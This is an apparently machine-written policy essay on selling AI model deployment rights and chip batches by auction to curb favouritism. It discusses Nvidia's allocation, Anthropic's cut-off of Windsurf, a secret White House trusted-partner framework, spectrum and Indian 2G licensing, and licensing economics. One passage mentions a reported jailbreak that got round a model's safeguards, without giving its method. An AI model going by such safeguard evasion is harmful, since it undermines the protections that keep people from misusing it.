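# Auctioning AI deployment rights and chip batches to limit favouritism: auction formats and limits on how often to sell

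## How AI models and chips are allocated today

An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to write text and code, answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers are companies that train such models; the leading ones in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Deployers run models, or build products on them, for users. Many deployers are start-ups that have never trained a model and pay a developer for access to one. The large developers are also deployers, since they sell products of their own. Training and running models takes specialised chips called accelerators ("chips" for short), and their best-known seller is Nvidia. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that payments for access to models passed $37 billion in 2025,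 three times the 2024 figure.

AI models and chips have prices, but price alone does not determine who gets them. Chips and data centres take a long time to build, so supply cannot quickly match a jump in demand, and a chipmaker that does not raise its price has to choose whom to serve first. Access to models is limited partly because every answer uses chip time, although copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Some models are also dangerous in the wrong hands, and a developer may not want to supply a competitor. So someone first decides which customers can buy, and the price applies only to them.

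Chips are not always scarce. Late in 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. During a glut, a chipmaker can do little to favour particular buyers. Preferential access is most valuable when a new chip or model has just come out and is in short supply.

### Nvidia's queue

"We allocate fairly," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on an earnings call in February 2024, when Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet could not get enough of the company's chips (Fortune, 2024). He described the process in more detail to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. Nvidia forecasts demand with its customers, then fills purchase orders first in, first out. It may pass over a customer whose data centre is not ready, which Huang said helps keep up the throughput of Nvidia's own factory. Nvidia never sells to the highest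 bidder. Huang called selling to the highest bidder a "bad business practice" because Nvidia wants customers to be able to depend on a quoted price, whatever happens to demand.

Patel had offered Huang a different account, in which Nvidia spreads scarce chips among young cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda because it wants them to exist. These companies, known as neoclouds, buy chips and rent out the computing power. Huang said the premise was wrong. He also denied a story that Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk had begged him for chips over dinner, though he confirmed that the dinner took place.

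Nothing in this record shows that Nvidia has favoured anyone, but it would have considerable room to do so. South (2026), in *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder*, reckons that in a shortage the market-clearing price would almost certainly be above Nvidia's list price. Buyers at the front of the queue gain the difference, which makes a place there worth lobbying for. Nvidia also decides whether a data centre is ready, and it has a financial interest in some of the companies waiting. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia to a central bank for its customers. On investments in developers, at least, Huang has said that Nvidia backs all of them to avoid picking winners.

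Nvidia's discretion seems to have grown since then. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that neoclouds must disclose their customers and how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates them any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre runs late. The company declined to comment. Faisal links the demand to a US rule of November 2026 that requires licences for overseas data centres supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. On that reading, Nvidia is only being careful about the law, though it would also learn a good deal from the lists about who stands to gain from each shipment.

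### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf sold a coding agent, a program that writes software on a user's instructions, and relied on access to Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic cut off that access in mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler, an Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was becoming tied to a rival.

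Ramzanali and Wheeler write as advocates. Both have proposed neutrality rules that would bar developers from discriminating unjustly among deployers, and they describe the decision as a kill switch that a dominant supplier used on a competitor. They also report Anthropic's reason second-hand. That reason is an ordinary commercial one, since few would expect a company in most industries to supply its rival's subsidiary. But the case is less comfortable because OpenAI had not bought Windsurf when Anthropic acted, and Anthropic was itself competing with Windsurf through its own coding agent, Claude Code. Many deployers are in Windsurf's position, as OpenAI has been buying makers of coding, personal finance and health applications, and Google puts its Gemini models into its own search, mail and maps.

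### The White House and its trusted partners

Until the summer of 2026, developers chose the first users of their strongest models. Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before anyone else has it, and developers and officials together select the "trusted partners" who get access next. All of this is voluntary on paper, and the order disclaims any authority for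 mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline. On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, and on the same day OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI had about 20 such customers, according to 2 News. It complied with the request but said in the same statement that such a process should not become the long-term default.

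Broad access to these models followed within weeks, but who chooses the early users remained in dispute. In July, sources told CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026) that future releases of this kind would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

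The administration cited national security throughout, with some basis. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos could find software flaws that attackers might exploit. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the June directive also followed a dispute over a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which adversaries might have used. Critics mostly object to how the decision was made. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it arbitrary because officials had applied no formal test or agreed threshold, and said it was hard to tell whether it was a safety measure or a way to punish a company the administration disliked. The administration and Anthropic were already in dispute over the military's use of the company's models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though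 hostile, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Officials finished the voluntary framework around 1 August and went through it with a group of companies three days later. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that the reason was unclear. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), a source said that only a handful of companies attended and that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that reportedly decide which models are reviewed. Forlini's sources said some smaller companies were among those present. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September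 more than 25 organisations from left and right had asked for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Officials withheld the seven-page framework itself under the exemptions for classified information, material protected by another statute and privileged internal papers, which is the closest they have come to giving a public reason. Protect Democracy also asked for documents identifying the trusted partners but received none.

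### Favouritism, capture and lawful selection

Favouritism means giving one company better access than another for reasons the published rules do not allow. A government does not show favouritism when it withholds a model from buyers who fail a security check, if the check is in the rules and is the same for every buyer. A chipmaker that obeys an export ban does not show favouritism either.

Nvidia has not published its new requirements for neoclouds, Ramzanali and Wheeler cite no published rule behind the Windsurf decision, and the White House framework is secret. Outsiders therefore cannot show that any of these gatekeepers played favourites, and the gatekeepers cannot easily rebut the charge. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which an administration, under the present arrangement, secretly names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election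 and refuses the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened. Some secrecy may well be necessary, because a detailed account of a cyber test could help the people the test is meant to guard against. But a court or an inspector can read a classified rule, and the think tank asks for judicial review and mandatory disclosure whenever the executive restricts a model.

Capture occurs when a party steers the rules meant to restrain it, or the way they are applied. Unlike favouritism, which can arise from the gatekeeper's own preferences alone, capture requires a regulated party to influence the gatekeeper. Smaller developers fear capture when they hear that the largest ones discussed the review framework with officials in private. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist of the Federal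 Trade Commission, described how it could start, with companies putting their time into "competing for political favors" instead of improving their products. Suspicions of favouritism and capture can involve the same company. Critics saw Anthropic as the victim of official hostility in June, and it was among the companies that got to review the framework in August.

### The proposal and the vocabulary of auctions

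One response is to sell access by auction. A developer, or a government that controls access to a model, would auction deployment rights, which are permissions to run or sell a given model for a stated period and on stated terms. A chipmaker would auction chip batches, each a fixed number of accelerators sold together. Published rules would set who may bid, and the qualified bidders who offered the most would win. A pacing rule would limit how often, or how much, the seller may sell in a given period.

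A bid is an offer to buy a stated quantity at a stated price, and a lot is the unit in which the seller offers the goods. Suppose a chipmaker offers 1,000 accelerators in ten lots of 100. One company bids for six lots at $4 million each, a second for three lots at $3.5 million each, and a third for four lots at $3 million each. The seller fills the highest bids first, so the first company gets six lots, the second gets three, and the third gets the one lot left. The clearing price, at which demand matches supply, is $3 million, because the companies want nine lots just above that price and thirteen just below it. A reserve price is the lowest price at which the seller will sell. With a reserve price of $3.2 million, the tenth lot would stay unsold.

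If the chipmaker instead drops the auction and posts a list price of $2.5 million, the three companies order thirteen lots but only ten exist, so someone in the sales department decides whose order to cut. Nvidia is in roughly this position during a shortage, if South is right about the list price.

Economists call a lot's value private when it depends on the bidder's own circumstances, such as a finished data centre or a product that needs a particular model, and common when it is the same for everyone but unknown in advance. When the value is common, the bidder with the most optimistic guess tends to win and overpay. Chips and models have some of both kinds of value. The rent that a chip will earn next year is largely a common value, and the fall in rental rates late in 2026 would have hurt anyone who had bid expecting the shortage to last. Model rights carry a similar risk. About a week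 after the broad release of GPT-5.6, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with it, and a deployer's expensive long-term right to the American model would have lost value at once.

An auction would create a record of bids, and anyone who could see it would know why the winner won. A gatekeeper would still decide who qualifies, how large the lots are and when the sale takes place. An auction would also give up the steady prices that Huang says his customers value, and the goods might just go to the richest companies.

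Neither Nvidia nor the White House allocates by auction, and Anthropic did not in the Windsurf case. Anyone designing such an auction would have to draw on separate bodies of work, on auction theory and on sales of radio spectrum, electricity, government debt, emission allowances and car permits. Those goods are only partly like chips and models. For example, an AI model, unlike a spectrum licence, can become outdated within a week because a competitor has released a better one.

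## Auctions compared with hearings, queues, lotteries and fixed prices

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carries broadcasts and mobile calls. Two users of the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments license each band to one user per area. American officials have at various times chosen licensees by queue, hearing, lottery and auction, and their experience is the closest thing we have to a trial comparing these methods.

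### The argument for auctions

The argument that auctions limit favouritism has three premises: bids determine the winner, the seller publishes the rule before anyone bids, and outsiders can see whether the seller departs from it. In *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (2001), Kwerel and Strack called auctions fair, objective and open, and argued that hearings invite charges of bias and political pressure. Both worked at the time for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs US spectrum auctions.

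Bids determine the winner only among the companies the seller admits and only for the lots the seller has drawn up. In its first large sale of mobile telephone licences, the FCC restricted bidding by existing cellular companies and assigned three of the 102 licences outside the auction, under an older policy of rewarding pioneers. In *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for the Congressional Budget Office, Bazelon, Beider and Moore concluded that such choices matter more for efficiency than the type of auction does. The same seems true of favouritism. A chipmaker that wanted to help one cloud company could sell chips only in lots too large for anyone else's data centre.

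Auctions leave less to officials' judgment than hearings do, although the FCC also published its criteria before a hearing. Two honest officials will agree that $3.5 million is more than $3 million, but they can disagree about which applicant would better serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", the American legal standard since 1927.

A bidder in a sealed auction may have no way to tell whether the auctioneer has broken the rules. Even in an open auction, bidders can't see what the seller will do afterwards. NextWave won the most licences in an FCC auction reserved for small businesses and firms owned by women or minorities, but the FCC later found that the company had broken the limit on foreign ownership. According to Bazelon and colleagues, the FCC gave NextWave six months to comply and indicated that, if it failed to, the licences would be cancelled only if that was in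 the public interest, which was the standard officials had used in hearings.

Auctions also make favours worth less. In the earlier example, the list price of each of the ten lots of chips was $500,000 below the clearing price, so it would be worth spending up to $5 million on lobbying to get all ten. In an auction, the buyers would pay that money to the seller. Kwerel and Strack make a similar point about hearings, where applicants spend heavily on lawyers and engineers whose work is of little use to anyone else. But spectrum revenue goes to the public, while the proceeds of a chip auction would go to the chipmaker unless a government was selling.

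Kwerel and Strack also argue that auctions do not raise prices for consumers, since a licensee charges what the market will bear regardless of what it paid for the licence. Their argument assumes that the seller makes as much spectrum available as possible. A private seller of chips or model rights might hold some back to raise the price.

All the alternatives leave somebody with discretion as well, though not at the same moment.

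| Rule | Who has discretion | When |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | The seller | Before the sale, over bidders, lots and dates; afterwards, over enforcement |
| Comparative hearing | The officials who judge the applicants | At the decision itself |
| First come, first served | Whoever runs the queue | When opening or closing it, and when deciding what counts as being first |
| Lottery | Whoever sets the entry requirements | Before the draw |
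| Posted price | The seller | When setting the price, and again if orders exceed supply |
| Duty to serve on equal terms | The supplier, then a regulator or court | Every day, and later if a customer complains |

### From hearings to auctions in the United States

In the early 1920s the American government licensed radio stations in the order they applied. From 1927 it settled rival claims mainly by comparative hearing, in which each applicant argued that it deserved the licence and other parties could give evidence for or against it. Critics said officials often decided on the basis of trivial differences or political favouritism. Hearings were also slow, and those for cellular telephone licences in the 30 largest markets took more than two years.

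The White House also selects trusted partners for new AI models on the merits, but with fewer safeguards than radio licensing had. Companies that wanted a radio licence knew the criteria and could argue their case in a formal proceeding.

Congress authorised lotteries in 1982, reasoning that any applicant who met minimum standards would do. A fair draw leaves no room for favouritism, so in that respect a lottery is arguably better than an auction. But entering cost little and winners could resell their licences, so the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences, many of them from speculators. Some winners made tens of millions of dollars by luck alone. Officials could have banned resale, but Kwerel and Strack argue that a ban only hides the windfall and can leave a licence with someone who uses it poorly. Officials running a lottery for model rights would also have to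 choose between allowing resale and banning it.

Congress authorised the FCC to auction licences in 1993. The FCC put the average time to award a licence at 720 days by hearing, 412 by lottery and 233 by auction. The agency was praising its own programme, and it had used the three methods in different periods and often for different kinds of licence. The GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, also found auctions quicker and cheaper, but was less sure how they affected small businesses.

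The FCC's first auction, in July 1994, raised $617 million, whereas hearings had raised nothing beyond any fees. Gregson reports in *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* that by October 1997 the FCC had held 14 auctions with winning bids of $23 billion, of which it had collected about $12 billion. The small businesses in NextWave's auction had ten years to pay, and several soon defaulted. Kwerel and Strack put the total at over $32 billion from 32 auctions by early 2001.

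An average of 233 days would be far too slow for AI. Broad access to the models restricted in June 2026 followed within weeks, so an eight-month auction would have sold rights to models that were already widely available. A model auction would need bidders who had qualified in advance and rules set before the model was ready.

Auctions also depend on gatekeepers being willing to hold them. Economists proposed spectrum auctions in the 1950s, but Congress did not allow them until 1993, and even then it left out radio and television. In *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, Hazlett argues that this was partly because regulators wanted to influence broadcasters. If he is right, the gatekeepers who most value choosing their customers will be the last to adopt auctions.

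### India's 2008 telecom licences

In 2007 India's telecommunications department was issuing licences for second-generation (2G) mobile service, each bundled with some spectrum, at a price set in 2001. Officials were supposed to rank applicants by the date their applications arrived, according to *Issue of Licences and Allocation of 2G Spectrum* (2010), a report by the national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General.

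In the Supreme Court's February 2012 judgment in *Centre for Public Interest Litigation v. Union of India*, Justice Singhvi described how the minister, A. Raja, handled this queue. On 24 September 2007 the department announced that it would take applications until 1 October. It had received 575 by then. In November Raja changed the cut-off to 25 September, which eliminated 343 of them, and the department did not announce the new date until 10 January 2008. Some property companies with no experience of telecoms had applied on 24 September, a day before the new cut-off.

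Raja also decided that priority would go to the company that first met the conditions of its letter of intent, the department's preliminary offer, rather than the one that applied first. On 10 January the department gave applicants 45 minutes to collect their letters. Companies met the conditions for 78 applications that same day, even though the conditions included bank guarantees, which take time to arrange. Singhvi concluded that some of the companies had known in advance. The companies replied that newspapers had already predicted licences for January. Some companies that had applied in 2004 and 2006 ended up behind others that had applied in 2007.

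The prime minister had asked Raja to consider an auction. Raja replied within hours that an auction would be unfair to newcomers, because existing operators had received their spectrum without one. The telecoms regulator had given a similar reason for keeping the old price. The Court rejected this reasoning and found that Raja "wanted to favour some companies at the cost of the Public Exchequer".

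The size of the public's loss is much less clear. The auditor calculated it in four ways, with results ranging from 57,666 crore to 176,645 crore rupees, according to Firstpost (a crore is ten million), or very roughly $13 billion to $39 billion at the time. The auditor warned that any such figure could only be "presumptive". One method relied on what foreign investors paid for shares in the new licensees. Swan, for instance, paid 1,537 crore for its licences and transferred about 45 per cent of its equity for more than 3,544 crore. But the telecommunications department maintained that the investors' money was meant for building networks, and The Hindu reported that a parliamentary committee called all the estimates "untenable".

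The Court cancelled all 122 licences, as reported in Governance Now's *SC scraps 122 2G spectrum licences granted under Raja's tenure* (2012), and ordered the government to issue new ones by auction. Singhvi called a well-publicised and impartial auction "perhaps the best method" of disposing of public property. He wrote that first come, first served was dangerous because anyone with inside information could get to the front of the queue. The November 2012 auction raised only about 9,400 crore rupees, a third of the government's target, and nobody bid for Delhi or Mumbai at the high reserve prices. An auction in early 2014 raised about 61,000 crore. These results are so far apart that it is hard to say what an auction in 2008 would have raised.

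In December 2017 a trial court acquitted Raja and all the other defendants, holding that prosecutors had failed to prove their case. The judge also doubted much of the accepted story. The acquittals did not restore the licences, because an allocation can be arbitrary without anyone having committed a crime. The Supreme Court of India (2022) was still dealing with one company's claim for a refund of its entry fee a decade after the cancellation.

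An auction would not by itself have stopped Raja from moving a deadline to shut out rival bidders, but it would have made doing so less profitable, because the remaining companies would have had to outbid each other instead of paying the 2001 price. Nvidia's queue has a similar weakness. It also takes readiness into account, so a customer with early word of a shipment could have its data centre ready before the others, though there is no evidence that Nvidia has tipped anyone off.

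### Posted prices

India's 2001 price was set by competitive bidding, but six years later it was so out of date that companies raced to pay it. With a posted price, the seller cannot choose among customers as long as supply covers every order. When supply falls short, the seller needs a second rule to decide who gets served, and India used a queue. Kwerel and Strack argue that officials cannot set the right fee without the information that an auction produces.

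A seller could instead raise the posted price until the queue disappeared, and that price would be close to the auction price. Huang's objection to selling to the highest bidder therefore applies to any price that clears the market.

### A duty to serve on equal terms

The main rival to an auction of model rights is a neutrality rule, which would require developers to treat similar customers alike. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes a sample statute modelled on American telephone law. The statute would prohibit "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, reliability and the model versions offered. Developers could still sell different tiers of service and refuse customers for reasons such as sanctions or fraud. They would have to publish their prices and their policies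 on priority and refusal of service. The rule would cover a developer's own products and any company it had invested in.

Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer an act of Congress, though they think the Federal Trade Commission could try to write such a rule under its existing powers. The EU's law on large digital platforms already bans much of this conduct, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

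Neutrality deals better than an auction with what happens after the sale. A deployer sends requests to a model all day, and a developer that wanted to hurt it could slow the answers or delay access to the next version. The winner of a deployment right would have no protection against this unless the terms of the right included it. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a similar case with chips, in which a Federal Trade Commission investigation found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for leading chips to serve a developer it had partnered with.

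The rule is much weaker in a shortage. The sample statute forbids a developer to favour its affiliates when computing power is short, but it does not set out how to divide that power among the other customers. Suppose the chipmaker in the earlier example had such a duty, with ten lots to sell and orders for thirteen, and cut every order in proportion. The company that asked for four lots would get about three. If it had asked for eight while the others ordered as before, it would have got nearly five, more than it wanted. Treating orders equally therefore rewards buyers who exaggerate, and the supplier then has to judge which orders are genuine.

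A shortage also gives a developer an excuse that is hard to check. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, its spokesperson cited "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented the cut-off, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not similarly situated to its other customers. A regulator or court would have had to decide, probably long after Windsurf's users had left.

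The rule would also fit awkwardly with the White House's approach to new models. The statute exempts whatever the law requires, but the government's framework is formally voluntary, so a developer that served only the customers officials had approved would have to persuade a court that turning away the rest was reasonable.

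## What a right to deploy a model is, and how many to sell

A spectrum licence names a band of frequencies, an area and a number of years, so the winner knows roughly what it has bought. No such standard exists for a right to deploy an AI model. The seller would have to write the terms before taking bids, and terms that favour some bidders could make the outcome unfair even if the auction itself is fair.

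### The terms of the right

A trained model consists of billions of numbers called weights. A deployer with a copy of the weights can run the model on its own chips for as long as it likes, and the developer cannot slow it down or cut it off. But nobody can reliably get the copy back if the model turns out to be dangerous. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights, runs the model itself and returns answers over the internet. That is safer, but the developer can cut the deployer off, as happened to Windsurf.

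A hosted right must therefore specify how much text the deployer may send per hour, how fast the answers must come back, and what the developer owes if the service falls short.

Capacity also determines whether the rights are scarce. Unlike a radio frequency, a model can serve any number of companies at once if there are enough chips to run it. When chips are scarce, the seller could divide the available capacity into equal units and auction those. When chips are plentiful, the seller decides how many rights to issue, and issuing fewer makes each one more valuable. The extreme case is an exclusive right, which only one deployer in a market may hold.

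The right also needs an end date and a rule about new versions. A two-year right to GPT-5.6 alone would have been a poor purchase once Kimi K3 appeared. If the right covers successors, the contract must define them, or the developer could release its best work under another name. Short rights avoid this problem but give a deployer little time to recover the cost of building a product.

Resale lets a deployer that misjudged its needs sell the right to someone with a better use for it. Speculators would have less to gain than they did from the American spectrum lotteries, because the winner of an auction has paid close to the market price. The original seller would still have to limit resale to companies that had passed the same checks as the original bidders.

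Revocation on safety grounds is probably the hardest term to write. When Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, anyone with a paid right to either model would have lost its use through no fault of their own. Bidders would want published grounds for revocation, someone other than the seller to judge whether those grounds are met, and a refund for the unused period. A developer that could revoke rights at will might run a fair auction and then remove a winner it disliked. A refund would make that expensive, but a very large one could make a developer hesitate to shut down a dangerous model.

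### Rights from developers and permits from regulators

A developer that sells a right promises to supply a service, while a regulator that sells a permit only lifts a prohibition, so the winner still has to find a developer willing to supply the service. The first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol needed something like both a right and a permit, since OpenAI supplied only those the administration had approved.

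Developers and regulators also have different reasons to limit how many rights they grant. A developer may be short of chips, or may earn more by selling fewer rights. A regulator would limit permits because each extra user adds some risk of misuse or theft. A high bid does not show that the bidder will guard the model well, so the regulator would have to screen applicants for safety first and hold an auction only if more of them passed than it was willing to admit. It should probably not keep the proceeds, since an agency that earns money from scarce permits has a reason to keep them scarce.

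### Four competing deployers

In the 1980s, economists worked out how many patent licences a private seller would choose to sell. In the standard case, an inventor owns a process that lowers production costs, makes no products, and sells licences to companies that compete with one another. A developer with no products of its own is in much the same position. Many developers do have products, which gives them further reasons to limit the number of licences. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *How to License Intangible Property*, pointed out that what one company will pay for a licence depends on how many of its rivals have one. A posted price is therefore not the most profitable way to sell.

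In this example, four deployers sell the same service. Each decides how much to supply, and the market price falls by 1 for every unit they supply in total. At zero supply, the price would be 10 above their unit cost. The model cuts a licensed deployer's unit cost by 2.

A deployer that supplies one more unit earns its margin, the price minus its unit cost, but lowers the price by 1 on every unit it already sells. It therefore expands until its output equals its margin. If Q is the total output of all four deployers, the margin is 10 − Q without a licence and 12 − Q with one. With k licences, the four outputs add up to Q = 40 + 2k − 4Q, so Q = 8 + 0.4k. Each licensed deployer then supplies 4 − 0.4k and each unlicensed one 2 − 0.4k. Profit is margin times output, so it equals output squared.

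With one licence, the winner supplies 3.6 and earns 12.96, while each loser supplies 1.6 and earns 2.56. A deployer would pay up to the difference, 10.4, to win, and competition among the four pushes the price to that level. With two licences, the difference is 10.24 − 1.44 = 8.8, and the seller earns 17.6. With three, it is 7.84 − 0.64 = 7.2, and the seller earns 21.6.

Selling four licences to four deployers is different, because everyone gets a licence whatever they bid and nobody has a reason to bid more than zero. The seller therefore needs a reserve price. A deployer that refused to pay it would face three licensed rivals and earn 0.64, while one that paid would earn 5.76 before deducting the price. The highest reserve price that all four will accept is the difference, 5.12, which earns the seller 20.48 in total.

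| Licences | Total output | Profit with a licence | Profit without | Price per licence | Seller's revenue | Consumers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | – | 4.00 | – | 0 | 32.00 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 12.96 | 2.56 | 10.40 | 10.40 | 35.28 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 10.24 | 1.44 | 8.80 | 17.60 | 38.72 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 7.84 | 0.64 | 7.20 | 21.60 | 42.32 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 5.76 | 0.64 if one refuses | 5.12 | 20.48 | 46.08 |

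Consumers' benefit is the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay, which here is half of Q squared. It is highest with four licences, but the seller prefers three. If a regulator made the seller offer four, the seller would lose 1.12, about 5 per cent of its revenue, and consumers would gain 3.76.

In this example, a profit-maximising seller leaves one deployer without a licence partly because it uses an auction. If the seller instead posted a fee and let anyone buy, a deployer that declined would leave one fewer licence in use, whereas in an auction a rival would take its place. The deployer therefore loses less by declining, so the seller cannot charge as much. To sell three licences it could ask only 7.84 − 1.44 = 6.4 each, for a total of 19.2. It would earn more by charging 5.12 and selling to all four deployers.

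The seller has shown no favouritism here, since all four deployers could bid and all end up with the same profit of 0.64 after paying. But the deployer without a licence supplies less than a third as much as each of the others, and a real company in that position might not stay in business long. The seller could produce the same result on purpose if it knew which deployer was likely to bid least.

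Kamien and Tauman (1986) found in *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* that a fixed fee was better for both the inventor and consumers than a royalty, which is a charge per unit of output. Developers that charge for hosted access by the amount of text processed are in effect charging a royalty. In the example, the seller's best royalty is 2 per unit. This cancels the whole cost saving, so output stays at 8, consumers gain nothing and the seller earns only 16.

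They also found that the inventor sells to a single company only when the innovation is "drastic", meaning the sole licensee could charge its full monopoly price and its rivals still could not compete. In the example, the model would have to cut unit cost by at least 10, instead of 2, to be drastic. A developer that wants to sell an exclusive right may therefore have a model that is very far ahead of the alternatives, or a motive other than the licence fee.

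Later work is more favourable to royalties. According to *Patents and Licenses*, royalties can earn more than fees or auctions when the industry is large enough, and a seller that combines a royalty with a fee or an auction will often do best by licensing practically every company. In the four-firm example, though, the seller could earn roughly 20.9 from four licences with a royalty of about 0.46 per unit and a fixed fee, slightly less than the 21.6 it gets from auctioning three.

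Economists also disagree about whether sellers issue too few licences or too many. Katz and Shapiro concluded that a seller's incentive to spread an innovation is typically too weak. Creane replied in *Socially excessive dissemination of patent licenses* that it can be too strong, and that a seller may profit from issuing several licences when society would be better off with none. So a rule that maximised the number of deployment rights would not always be best for society, even leaving safety aside.

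The numbers should not be applied directly to AI. Real deployers differ in size, a model may improve a product instead of making it cheaper, and a company that loses an auction for one model can often license another. A company with a good alternative loses less if it is outbid, so it bids less, and the seller has less reason to restrict supply. When chips limit how many deployers a model can serve, the seller may offer few rights for that reason alone. The example applies best to a model with no close substitute and enough computing power to serve everyone who wants it.

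### When a rival's win hurts the loser

A deployer would pay 10.4 for the only licence. Of this, 8.96 is the increase over its old profit of 4, and the other 1.44 is what it would lose if a rival had the licence instead. Companies would thus bid for model rights partly to use a model and partly to keep it from others, and an established company might buy mainly to block a newcomer.

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, asked how a seller could earn the most when others fear who might buy. They open with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that somebody else would buy them. Ukraine was in effect paid not to sell. It agreed to give the missiles up, and received large payments from the American government and, it seems, the cancellation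 of about $900 million in debts to Russia.

The same logic applies to an exclusive right to deploy a model. Suppose three deployers want the right, which would add 5 to the winner's profit and take 3 from each loser's. In an ordinary auction, each deployer bids up to 8, its own gain plus the loss it avoids, and the seller earns 8. Suppose the seller instead offers to keep the model off the market if all three pay slightly less than 3, but says it will give the right to a rival if one refuses. Refusing would reduce a deployer's profit by 3, so all three pay, and the seller earns almost 9 without selling the right.

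In the complete version of the scheme, each buyer pays up to the greatest harm that any rival's win could do to it, minus the harm it actually suffers. Selling nothing is most profitable when, for every possible winner, the total harm to the losers exceeds the winner's gain. In the three-deployer case, the harm is 6 and the gain is 5, so the seller does best by selling nothing. In the four-firm example, a single licence causes harm of 4.32 and a gain of 8.96, so the seller would rather sell. Jehiel and colleagues call the result efficient, but they count only the seller and the buyers, not the consumers who would have had a cheaper service.

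Losers may have to pay even when the seller does not know how much each buyer wants the item. Jehiel and colleagues take two buyers who each value the item at anywhere between 0 and 1, and who would each suffer harm of anywhere between 0 and 1 if the other won. The best reserve price is 3/4, compared with 1/2 if winning did no harm. If a buyer stays away, the seller gives the item to the other, which harms the absent buyer by 1/2 on average. If the buyer takes part but bids too low to win, the other wins only if it values the item above 3/4. That happens a quarter of the time, so the average harm is 1/8. The seller can charge the difference, 3/8, to a buyer with no chance of winning.

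This depends on the buyers believing the threat. Ukraine could dismantle its missiles in front of inspectors, but a developer could collect the payments and release the model a month later, or release a similar one under a new name. Another developer might also release a similar model. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons*, a later paper on the same problem, considers a seller that destroys the unsold item or threatens to. Deleting a model's weights would be less convincing, because the developer would still know how to train another. Competition authorities would probably also take an interest in rival companies paying to keep a product off the market.

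The scheme also requires the seller to target each absent company by giving a deployment right to the competitor it fears most, which is close to the favouritism the auction was meant to prevent. Two published rules would together prevent this: only winners pay, and the seller may not change the number of rights after seeing who has turned up.

Even with such a rule, harm between rivals makes bidding less predictable. Jehiel and Moldovanu's *Strategic nonparticipation* (1996) found that some buyers do best by staying away, although that does not protect them from the harm. For instance, if two deployers fear a third, each may hope that the other will pay to outbid it. Their later survey, *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (2005), shows that when buyers can harm one another, standard auctions may have several possible outcomes and need not put the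 item where it does most good. Selling more licences does not protect the losers either. In the four-firm example, a deployer without a licence earns a profit of 2.56 when one licence is sold, but only 0.64 when three are. Although losing is then worse, bids still fall from 10.4 to 7.2, because the winners compete with one another and their profit falls by more than the losers' does.

### Rights that lose value over time

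A company that wins a long-term right may keep it after someone else has found a better use for it. *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2021) proposes a licence that never expires. At regular intervals the seller takes back a fixed share of it, and the holder has to buy that share back at auction or give up the whole licence.

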